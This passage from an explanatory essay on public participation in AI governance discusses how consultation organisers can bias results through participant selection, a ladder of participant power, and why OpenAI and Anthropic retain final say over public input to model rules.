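This was a research model, and Claude kept the employees' constitution at the time. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. The company has also run the large survey and the interviews described earlier.

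### Steering the result by choosing who counts

Because honest organisers can disagree about whom to include, dishonest ones can easily hide a bad motive. Seth Baum (2024) explains in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that designers can compare several defensible rules and choose the one they expect to give the result they want.

An official in the city could easily do this by citing a respectable theory, without falsifying any answers. One who doesn't want to pay staff to explain decisions can appeal to the all-affected principle and survey all adults, of whom only 44% want explanations. An official who supports explanations can instead appeal to the all-subjected principle and survey only claimants, of whom 90% want them.

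Organisers can also keep people out without changing the official rule. Baum mentions telling political opponents the wrong date for an election. A city could invite everyone but write only in the main language, or hold its meetings when most claimants are at work. Organisers can also manipulate the rest of the process, for example with loaded questions. Baum compares this to the sham elections that authoritarian governments hold to appear legitimate.

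Baum defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes the collective result in a direction the person acting prefers, so it can be good. Campaigners for women's suffrage changed who counted, and most people now think they were right. By this definition, a city that makes a special effort to recruit claimants who know little of the main language may be manipulating the result. It can defend this by publishing its reasons and weighting the answers correctly. Baum argues that designers need an ethical standard for telling good manipulation from bad, and that they can't get it from the consultation itself, because the manipulation may already have changed the result.

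Even a properly drawn random sample can reflect past wrongs. Baum points out that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the population of the Americas if not for genocide. They tend to give more weight to nature and future generations, so a perfect sample of people alive today gives those values less influence than they would otherwise have had.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account suggests that the company chose participants to get a particular answer. But readers can't see motives, so they need other safeguards. Organisers can announce the population, questions and aggregation rule before collecting answers, and show how the result would change under other reasonable choices. Huang and colleagues set their moderation criteria in advance and published their data, so anyone can try a different cut-off, but nobody can use the data to find out how the people who failed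 the screening would have voted.

### Participants' power over the outcome

Critics can object that who takes part hardly matters if the organisers are free to ignore the result. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that collective control of AI depends on which decisions are open to participants and how their input influences the outcome. They list decisions at every stage of development, beginning with whether to build the system at all. Neither company offered its participants that choice. Similarly, the city could consult people about how its fraud checks should work without asking whether software should select people for them at all.

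Ovadya and colleagues rank decision processes by how much power an organisation gives to participants. The examples from the city are invented.

| Level | Participants' power | In the city |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Officials write the rules for fraud checks |
| 1 | They inform the decision | A panel gives advice, and officials decide what to do with it |
| 2 | They write the decision, which takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance | The panel's rules apply unless the council votes them down and explains why |
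| 3 | Their decision is binding if it is feasible | The panel's rules apply if they are legal and the software can follow them |
| 4 | Certain events automatically start a binding process | The city must call a panel whenever it replaces the software |
| 5 | They also control when and how such processes take place | Residents decide when panels meet and what they may decide |

Ovadya and colleagues say that Collective Constitutional AI informed the development of a model, which corresponds to level 1. OpenAI's study is also at level 1, because the company could reject any proposal.

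The objection is right that a perfect sample can't influence a decision the organisers have already made. Level 1 still has some value, because once a company has published what participants wanted and what it refused, outsiders can ask it to justify the difference. Sampling matters more as participants gain power. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving binding power to an unrepresentative or poorly informed process can commit an organisation to a bad decision. Officials can correct the mistakes of an advisory panel with one claimant, but if the panel's decisions were binding, the other 49 members could stop claimants' rent payments.

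### Why the companies keep the final decision

OpenAI's main reason is that participants judged one prompt at a time. Someone who sees one request for a tailored political message may find it harmless, without considering what would happen if a campaign sent millions of such messages. People who approved of erotica for adults didn't have to weigh it against child safety or the risk that users would become emotionally dependent. OpenAI also had to consider whether its models could reliably recognise a user's intentions.

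A further reason is that no one person can keep track of all the model's behaviours, the training process and the consequences, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. Anyone at the company can therefore propose a change, and staff from many departments approve the final version. Public feedback is one of several sources of changes.

Anthropic edited the public's statements mostly for technical reasons. The team didn't know how training would work with a long, repetitive constitution, so it merged similar statements. Training was difficult even with the edited version. Early models answered "hey" by apologising for their previous harmful responses. The team doubted it could have succeeded without close help from the people who developed the training method.

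These are good reasons to let a company block a dangerous or unworkable rule, but weaker reasons to let it decide everything else. Participants who lack information can hear from experts before they decide, as members of citizens' assemblies do, and OpenAI agrees that future studies need more context and time for deliberation. Its internal review also considered product changes already under way, which may matter more to the company than to the public. The reviewers work for the company, and an outsider can't easily tell whether they rejected a proposal because it was unsafe or because it was inconvenient.

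OpenAI could share some of this power without giving up control of safety. The Model Spec already separates hard rules, which users can't override, from defaults such as tone, which they can. OpenAI could keep the hard rules and run a level 2 process for some of the defaults, publishing the acceptable reasons for a veto before anyone votes. The city could likewise keep its legal duties out of the vote and let a panel write the letter that tells claimants about a check.
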